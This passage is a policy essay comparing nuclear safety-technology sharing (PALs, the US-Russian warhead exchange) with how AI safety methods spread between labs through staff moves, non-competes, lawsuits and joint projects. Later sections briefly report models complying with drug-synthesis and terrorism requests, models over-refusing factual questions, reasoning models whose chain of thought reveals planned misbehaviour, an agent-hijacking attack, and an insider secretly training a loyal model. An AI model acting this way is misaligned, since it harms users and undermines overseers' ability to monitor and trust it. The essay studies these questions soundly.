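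Later PALs used codes of up to twelve digits and could disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Designers put them deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't cut around them. The locks also had to work alongside parts that protect against accidents. A "strong link" is a rugged switch that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to explode, such as a capacitor, chosen because it fails early in a fire. The weak link must fail before the strong link, even if the fire heats only one side of the warhead. Otherwise, a stray current could set the weapon off.

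That principle is easy to explain, but applying it to a particular warhead requires detailed knowledge of its materials and layout. A foreign adviser would have to learn about the recipient's design, and the recipient could infer much about the adviser's own weapons from the advice. Both sides would have to trust each other with secrets, which isn't necessary when one only describes a lock to the other.

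### Four chances to help

The first case, from 1961 to 1963, was the easy one. The Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know about early PALs while the American military was still installing them. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union later developed similar locks, but its leaders had their own reasons for wanting tight control over their generals and might have built them anyway.

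A country can also have a lock without using it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, because commanders feared they wouldn't have the real codes in a crisis. The Air Force replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. If Blair was right, the United States invented the PAL but had it for years without the norm of using it properly.

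China asked the United States for PAL technology but never got it. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and visited China's weapons laboratories. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, an earlier director, for the technology when he toured their test site in 1982. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

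In Ding's Chinese case, which runs from 1990 to 1999, American weapons scientists visited China nine times, but Washington still withheld complex safety devices. The visitors could see why China might want them. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", so an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosive could have caused a nuclear explosion. China also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident, and relied on strict handling rules instead. It eventually made at least one of these improvements without American help, since it claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in a test in July 1996.

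The Pakistani case runs from 1998, when Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons, to 2003. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided against it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) notes that the administration spent almost $100 million on other help. This included helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training, all of which can protect stored weapons without anyone looking inside a warhead. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own version of PALs.

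Only Russia received complex safety knowledge. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran from 1994 to 2007, American and Russian weapons laboratories shared technical information on protecting warheads from accidents, theft and unauthorised use.

Ding attributes this success to trust built during earlier joint tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The visiting team had to bring its own instruments, agree with its hosts on what it could record, and let them check that the instruments recorded nothing else. American and Soviet weapons scientists spent months at each other's sites and learned to work together without giving away secrets. In 1992 Hecker made his first visit to the Russian equivalent of Los Alamos, and regular cooperation between the laboratories followed. By the time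 the safety exchange began, some participants had known each other for six years.

### Why help an enemy, and why not?

The argument for sharing safety methods is mostly self-interest. A lock on American weapons does not stop a rogue Soviet officer from using Soviet ones. Agnew said that preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whether the country was India, Pakistan, China or Iran.

One objection is that helping a new nuclear power make its weapons safer condones its decision to acquire them. Pakistan had tested its weapons in defiance of American pressure, and if it had then received some of the best American safety technology, other governments might have expected the same treatment. The objection is weaker for a country such as Russia, whose arsenal nobody expected to disappear.

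Safer weapons may also encourage a government to take more risks with them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that American policymakers feared PALs would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall danger. The same kind of risk compensation appears in the race models. PALs had also made the United States more comfortable about spreading its own weapons widely across Europe.

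A third worry is that someone who understands exactly how an American PAL disables a warhead has a better chance of getting around the lock on a stolen one. The Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for information about PALs in the 1990s because it believed that answering would disclose too much about American weapon design.

Agence France-Presse reported that Pakistanis suspected American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn their weapons off. They were also reluctant to reveal details of their arsenal. Engineers need such details to fit a modern permissive action link (PAL), so the transfer might have failed even if Washington had approved it.

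### Did trust or politics decide?

Politics alone could explain the same four outcomes. On this view, the US government shared safety technology when it suited the administration in office, and contact between scientists resulted from that choice.

| Case | What was at stake | Earlier joint work | Political relations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs | Hardly any | Hostile | Described |
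| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Many visits, few joint projects | Mixed, then poor | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Hardly any | Poor, then close after 2001 | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods | Joint tests and laboratory visits | Good, then cooler | Shared |

Friendship between governments does not explain the cases in the table well. The United States described PALs to the Soviet Union, its main enemy, just after the two had nearly gone to war, but refused to provide them to Pakistan when it badly needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. Ding's theory explains both cases. The Soviet Union needed only the idea, while the Americans and Pakistanis had never worked together on anything as sensitive as a warhead.

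China's case fits the theory less well. American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other for years by October 1994, when Hecker took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory. The Chinese hosts were particularly interested in weapons safety. Hecker recommended starting with basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and included weapons safety among the first subjects. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, which are ways to guard and track nuclear material. A committee of officials from several agencies supervised every contact, and the Los Alamos scientists lost touch with many of the weapons designers they had met.

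The programme then collapsed for reasons that had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories. A few years later both sides wanted to resume, but a Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge could get his government to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". A Chinese colleague told Hecker that the accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because even their families and friends seemed to believe they had copied their work.

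Hecker helped to run the programme, so he has a motive to blame Washington for its end. Ding could also reply that a visit is much less than joint work. Three of the five Americans who toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990 were associated with intelligence analysis, which was a poor basis for discussing how a warhead might fail. The first joint projects began only in 1997 and concerned the security of nuclear material. The Americans and Chinese had no equivalent of the 1988 tests.

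But they had no equivalent partly because the State Department ruled out most of the joint science. Likewise, American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's explosions only because their governments had agreed to it. Whether engineers could build the relationship needed to share complex methods seems to have depended on politics. Ding may be right that sharing fails without such a relationship, but the Chinese case suggests that governments can prevent one from forming even when the engineers are willing.

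The legal explanation for the refusals is only partly convincing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them. Pakistan is one of those states under the treaty, but China is a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb before 1967, so the treaty was a much weaker reason for refusing China. In the early 1970s, American officials had found a way around the legal problem for France. French scientists described their work on PALs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, a method known as "negative guidance". This supports the political explanation, because Washington found a way to help when it wanted to. It also supports Ding's argument, because the method only works if the same experts keep meeting.

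Equality between the two sides may also have mattered. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China clearly had more to learn. In an exchange between equals, each side learns something in return for what it reveals. With only four cases, nobody can separate the effects of equality, trust and politics, because Russia had all three in its favour in 1994.

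### An exchange in which nobody changed jobs

The Russian case supports the idea that complex safety knowledge spreads through people, but gives much less support to the idea that researchers have to change employers to spread it. The Americans returned to Los Alamos and the other American laboratories, and the Russians to their own. In the same years, the United States was paying Russian weapons scientists partly to keep them from working for anyone else.

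Unlike a job move, an organised exchange lets the home laboratory keep its expert and decide in advance what the expert may discuss.

An exchange can still help a rival in less obvious ways. Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in specific American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research, because that knowledge would stay useful for much longer. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along similar lines. It also obtained some classified warhead information through espionage, although nobody has proved that the exchanges were the source. In 1999, a government panel that examined the losses still urged the US government not to end scientific contacts, because they could improve the safety and control of nuclear weapons.

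Exchanges are also slow and easy to cancel. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at a nuclear security centre near Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, helped host the meeting because strategic competition had derailed official cooperation (NTI, 2026). AI labs can't spend six years building trust when the best models go out of date within months. But many of their researchers have worked together before, so job moves may make a later exchange easier to arrange, even if they aren't the best way to pass on safety methods.

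### Which AI safety methods resemble an early PAL?

A standard for reporting AI incidents is a good candidate to spread between labs. It would define what counts as an incident, what a report should contain and who should receive it. A lab could adopt it after reading a few pages, without knowing anything about another lab's models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) places such standards among the protocols that rival countries could develop together at relatively low risk. The country that is ahead in technology may even be the one that learns from the other. RAND pointed out in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, and that American officials could learn from the results. As with the Minuteman codes, though, a lab could easily adopt the standard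 and then report nothing.

The security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is more like a modern PAL. A lab's defences depend on which machines hold the weights, which staff can access them and how the model gets from the training cluster to customers. A competitor with different systems couldn't simply copy those defences, and a full description would help a thief find weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that each developer's specific measures must stay confidential. They see more room for common technical standards, and for methods that would let an outsider check a lab's security without access to the weights, much as inspectors check nuclear material.

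Pakistan's objection could apply even to a shared tool of this kind, because a rival that helps write the software could hide a backdoor in it and later pretend to comply with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which was never possible with the inside of a warhead.

Some AI safety methods, such as RLHF, also improve the model, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND points out that developers can even turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking. For this reason, RAND prefers that the United States and China begin with non-technical subjects. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter.

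Among American labs, the methods that can't be written down are likely to be harder to spread. Someone who has spent three years protecting one lab's weights could greatly help a competitor with poor security to improve it. But that person would also know where the old lab's defences are weakest, which an organised exchange could avoid discussing.

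## Would keeping researchers in place lower the risk?

If labs can exchange safety methods without exchanging staff, it might be safer for researchers to stay where they are. Employers already have ways to keep them, such as contracts, lawsuits and shares that staff lose by leaving, though they mostly use these to protect profits. Any of these could still reduce catastrophic risk if it slows the spread of capabilities more than the spread of safety knowledge and does not silence staff who object.

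### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause is an employee's promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has treated these clauses as void since 1872. Since 2024 it has done so even if the employee signed elsewhere. North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban them. Many other states enforce them, some only for higher earners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the FTC dropped its appeal the following year.

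British courts enforce a non-compete only if the employer can show it is reasonable. Even so, about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting about six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Because the loser of a case usually pays the winner's legal costs, many employees obey clauses that a court might reject.

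Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-compete clauses in London. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* describes six-month restrictions for people working on Gemini models and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Some of them receive full pay while they wait, known as garden leave. Google said it used non-competes "selectively". One former employee doubted that anyone would hire a person who couldn't start for a year, because a year is so long in AI.

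British law on non-competes may soon change. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published a letter from 20 founders opposing non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, but he gave no detail (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and that autumn's Budget did little to clarify the plan (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). The competition regulator favours a ban below a certain salary and a time limit above it (CMA, 2026), which would still leave well-paid AI researchers under non-competes, though shorter ones. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to respond to a ban by switching to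 garden leave, so even a full ban might not free these researchers.

DeepMind's clauses have clearly not stopped people from leaving, since a quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. They do delay some moves, and a delay affects different kinds of knowledge differently. Suppose the details of a lab's current training run lose half their value every three months, skill in testing models for dangerous behaviour every 18 months, and research taste every five years. Then a recruit who has to wait arrives with:

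| What the researcher knows | Value left after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the current training run | 25% | 6% |
| How to test for dangerous behaviour | 79% | 63% |
| Research taste | 93% | 87% |

The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. Qian Xuesen's judgement was still useful to China after the United States had kept him from leaving for five years. A six-month wait removes most of the value of a lab's recent secrets. Extending the wait to a year removes little more and keeps a safety researcher idle for twice as long. Under a one-year clause, Jan Leike would have lost a year of safety research when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

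Paid garden leave also weakens a threat to quit. If OpenAI's staff had faced a year's wait before joining Microsoft in 2023, the board might not have given in. Someone on garden leave is still an employee with a duty of loyalty, so a researcher who resigns over safety may have to keep quiet until the leave ends, except for disclosures that whistleblowing law protects.

### What happened when states changed their rules

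The best evidence on non-competes comes from places that changed their law. In 1985 Michigan repealed an old statute and, apparently by accident, lifted its ban on non-competes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that still did not enforce such clauses. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, who are the closest match to AI researchers. Lawmakers had not meant to change the labour market, so a trend in that market is unlikely to have caused both the new law and the fall in moves.

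Hawaii, by contrast, banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that job changes rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4% after the ban. So non-competes deter some moves, but most people who want to leave still do.

Non-competes seem to have a larger effect on new firms and innovation. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study which found that stricter enforcement made employees less likely to leave their jobs, particularly knowledge-intensive ones, and less likely to join young start-ups. It also cites the FTC's estimate that a national ban would produce 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%, and 20% to 34% more patents. The FTC was arguing for the ban at the time, but independent research supports its conclusion about patents. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson,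 Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined every change in state enforcement from 1991 to 2014 and found that patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the decade after an average-sized tightening.

Employers argue that they invest more when staff can't take the results to a competitor. Some evidence supports this. In another study the department cites, moving from no enforcement of non-competes to average enforcement was associated with a 14% increase in training that taught or upgraded skills. The FTC thought that a ban might leave research spending unchanged or reduce it by up to 8.1%. Conti (2014), in *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?*, found that firms under strict enforcement took on more adventurous research. That is usually welcome, but an AI lab that is confident of keeping its secrets might put more money into a dangerous project.

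These studies count patents and job changes, but AI labs rarely patent the methods they most want to protect. The studies also can't show what would happen if every country restricted researchers at once. *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), by Marx, Singh and Fleming, found that when Michigan began enforcing non-competes, some of its inventors moved to states that did not, and the most valuable inventors were especially likely to go. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports a similar worry that DeepMind's clauses may push researchers abroad, so strict rules in London could strengthen labs in San Francisco.

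### When slower innovation helps

In most industries, a 17% fall in innovation would be a good reason to abolish non-competes, because people would wait longer for useful products such as new drugs and better batteries. AI is different if the next model is dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, because a delay would give researchers time to find out.

But the delay allows more safety work only if the restriction slows safety research less than capability research. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a fixed amount of capability research. If the restriction slows that research by 17% and doesn't affect safety research, safety researchers will have done 20% more work by the time the ability arrives (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). If it slows both by 17%, they will have done the same amount, and the only gain is extra time for things that don't depend on research speed, such as passing laws.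 If it slows capability research by 5% and safety research by 17%, they will have done 13% less.

No one has measured which of these is closest to the truth for AI, but there is some reason to fear the last. Rivals can often learn capability methods without hiring anyone, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, while safety methods that customers don't reward seem to spread more through researchers changing labs. A restriction on all staff could therefore block the moves that matter most for safety.

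### Lawsuits

Labs in California can't use non-competes, but they can still sue over trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think these suits have become a powerful tool because engineers are scarce and AI has relatively little other legal protection.

xAI's case against OpenAI shows how hard they are to win. In September 2025 xAI claimed that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code related to its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the next on 15 June, this time permanently. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting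 him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

Trade secret theft is easier to prove when someone has copied files. Waymo, Google's sister company, accused Anthony Levandowski of downloading some 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later received an 18-month prison sentence and then a presidential pardon. Lawsuits like this discourage people from taking knowledge that is written down, but they do little to keep research taste from moving with the researcher. California's courts also refuse to block someone from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably draw on what they know.

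Even a weak lawsuit can scare people out of changing jobs. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants, Axios reports. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, saying that Apple learned about OpenAI's future devices by rehiring someone who had spent six months there (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). It also accuses Apple of trying to "trap" departing workers and intimidate others who are considering leaving (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple denies the claims. OpenAI says 400 Apple workers had already joined it, so any intimidation can't have worked very well, although nobody knows how many others stayed because of it.

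The dispute is about consumer devices, but the same law applies to safety researchers. If a lab's monitoring failed last spring, the details are confidential, but they are also what a safety team at another lab most needs to know. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret while confidentially reporting a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, but not people who warn a new employer about a mistake at their old one.

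### Shares and secrecy

AI companies usually pay part of a salary in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over about four years. A researcher who leaves halfway through a $40 million grant gives up $20 million. A rich competitor like Meta can make up the difference, but a government institute or a non-profit like METR can't. Slow vesting therefore does more to prevent moves to organisations that could help every lab than moves between rich competitors. Researchers can also lose their unvested shares if their employer fires them for objecting.

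Competition limits how slowly a lab can vest its shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its requirement that new staff stay six months before receiving any shares. Still, long tenure also has some value for safety because, as Axios notes, research depends on teams that trust each other and frequent departures interrupt projects.

A lab can also let researchers leave but limit what each of them knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started to restrict some projects to small groups whose members could discuss them only with each other. The British department expects employers to do more of this if they lose non-competes. Of these tools, only this kind of secrecy also protects against spies and hackers.

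When a lab hides a project from most of its staff, fewer people can notice a mistake. Staff can't ask whether anyone is monitoring a model if they don't know it exists. More than a thousand employees could sign the July 2026 petition because they had a fair idea of what their labs were building. A lab could avoid part of the problem by including safety testers in every secret project. But those testers would then know more secrets than almost anyone else, and the lab would have a strong reason to stop them from leaving.

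### Limits on moves abroad

Governments can restrict people's movement in ways that employers can't. *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise* (Moody, 1997) describes how Russia kept restrictions on emigration for people with access to state secrets after the Soviet Union fell. A commission heard appeals and approved more than 90% of them. As of 1997, the open literature still contained no confirmed case of a Russian weapons designer helping another country's programme. This is weak evidence that the exit rules worked, because Russia also monitored experts' calls and emails, and the West was paying some of them to stay.

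Moody and others wanted more countries to punish citizens who joined foreign nuclear programmes, as the United States already did. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced a similar rule for chips, telling US citizens and permanent residents that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Some left their jobs at Chinese companies within days.

A rule like that for frontier AI would probably delay the transfer of some tacit knowledge to China, though the leading Chinese labs mostly recruit at home. It wouldn't affect the closest race, which is between American companies. Many researchers in America are foreign citizens, and some might leave early or never come because they fear being unable to go home. If the rule also covered safety research, it would end some of the kind of contacts that made the American-Russian warhead exchange possible.

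### A single project

Researchers can't carry secrets between rivals if they all have the same employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their leading AI projects into one. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

The main argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rival to race against. Safety specialists would not be split between labs, so one strong team could test every frontier model. The project would have only one set of security systems to defend, probably with government help. Each separate lab also adds to the chance that someone builds a system they can't control. Some people who responded to Forethought expected a merger to greatly slow capability research, which they saw as a benefit.

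Forethought doubts that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and governments might be able to restrain several companies by regulation. Competition can also help safety by encouraging labs to examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project would attract more determined spies, and if it grew bigger than the labs it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. People disagree about whether the US government could protect several projects as well as it could protect one.

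The effect on risk depends largely on China. If the West pooled its computing power in a joint project, it might gain a bigger lead and have time to pause for safety tests. But China could respond by merging its own labs or trying harder to steal model weights. Western leaders who had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause it.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate the danger. Suppose five American labs and one Chinese lab know each other's capabilities, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and enmity is 0.5. The average risk of disaster is 72%. If the American labs merge, leaving two teams, the risk falls to 42%. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a contest between states and raises enmity to 1, the risk is 67%, so most of the benefit disappears. The calculation leaves out the extra computing power of the merged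 project, which would widen its lead if China did not follow.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is the power it would give its leaders. There would be no Western competitor with the skill to expose misconduct, and the project would not have to sell its best models to stay in business. It would also be close to one government. Someone inside could secretly train a model to be loyal to a small group, and few outsiders would be able to detect it. Lawmakers could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but Forethought asks what would make its leaders respect them once they had enormous power.

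Researchers would also have less power to stop such leaders. They could still object (Hirschman's "voice"), but leaving (his "exit") would give them little leverage. Someone who resigned could not work on frontier AI anywhere else in the West, and a mass resignation would not benefit a competitor.

Keeping researchers at one employer can also lead them all to make the same mistake. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the same training and misread the reactor together. The US government created Livermore as a second warhead design laboratory and has kept both laboratories, which review each other's work. The programme had no need to please customers, so this choice suggests that a second group of experts helps catch mistakes.

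Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, although it calls this very uncertain. It would change its mind if, for example, only a single project could be kept secure, or if governments could not restrain racing between companies. The conclusion also depends on its view that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept all its arguments about power and still prefer one project.

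It also argues that the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise is a joint body that only trains and tests the basic models, while private companies adapt and sell them. In another, labs stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second keeps competitors, outside critics and alternative employers, and it resembles the common speed limit that reduced the risk most in Gan's calculations. Another possibility is an international project, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an attempt to find the best design for one.

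### Moving the knowledge instead

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated users seeking help with things like drug synthesis and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but got more wrong. Both labs learned about their own models without hiring anyone or revealing how they trained them.

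It was a modest test of cooperation because the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release. Relations between the companies were also fragile. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

A second tester helps most if it makes different mistakes. If two labs each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If their testers learned the job together and use the same methods, both could miss it nearly 20% of the time. The spread of researchers may make labs better at testing while making their checks on each other less useful.

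The Frontier Model Forum gives labs a more regular channel for safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A lab that discovers a new way around a safeguard can warn the others in a page or two. But xAI, whose safeguards were among the weakest in later tests, was not a member when the agreement was signed.

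Joint papers can spread a norm as well as a method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several outside groups. They noted that when reasoning models plan to misbehave, their written reasoning often reveals it, but some kinds of training could make this reasoning unreadable. They asked developers to measure how well people can still monitor the reasoning and to consider the result when making training decisions. A lab that follows this advice may have to give up a more efficient method, and doing so is easier if its competitors' researchers have endorsed the same restraint.

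Government institutes can go further because they see unreleased models from several labs. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano each joined one, where no competitor could use their experience to build a better product. In 2025 the American institute found that an attacker could combine weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The institute could then look for the same weaknesses in other labs' models.

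These institutes depend on access that labs mostly give voluntarily, and their own staff can leave too. Tomek Korbak, one of the two lead authors on the monitoring paper, went from the British institute to OpenAI. Someone who has just tested three labs' unreleased models is a better candidate for a compulsory wait before joining a lab than almost any ordinary employee, because each lab needs to trust that its secrets won't reach the others.

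### Who counts as safety staff?

One compromise is to let safety researchers move freely and restrict everyone else. American law firms offer a precedent. Bar rules prevent them from binding their lawyers with non-competes, so that clients can keep a lawyer they trust. When a lawyer moves, the new firm can often keep them off cases that involve a former client.

Job titles would be a poor basis for such a rule. In 2019, it would have let RLHF spread between labs, because safety researchers had developed it. John Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT and later did alignment work at Anthropic, so he would count as capability staff by his record and safety staff by his new job. Labs would also change titles to get around the rule. A company that wanted to hire a rival's best engineer could call the post "head of safe training", and one that wanted to keep its safety testers could call them research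 engineers.

Some skills belong to both groups, such as getting a model's best performance on a hacking task. Security staff are easier to classify because protecting model weights does not improve the model, but their former employer has its own reasons to keep them from joining a rival.

A rule based on what people know and where they are going would be harder to evade. Staff could move immediately to a government institute or a non-profit that doesn't train frontier models. Someone joining a competitor's safety team could also start immediately but would have to stay away from model training for six months. The few people who know the details of a current training run would wait six months on full pay before starting. Some information would still leak, because colleagues talk to each other, but the rule would allow most moves into safety work while making recent secrets less valuable.

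California would have to change a law more than 150 years old before a lab could enforce those waits. Britain has a better opportunity to change its law, since ministers have promised a bill but have not yet decided what it will contain. The options in the government's working paper depend on how long the clause lasts, the employee's salary and the size of the employer, but not on what the employee would do next.
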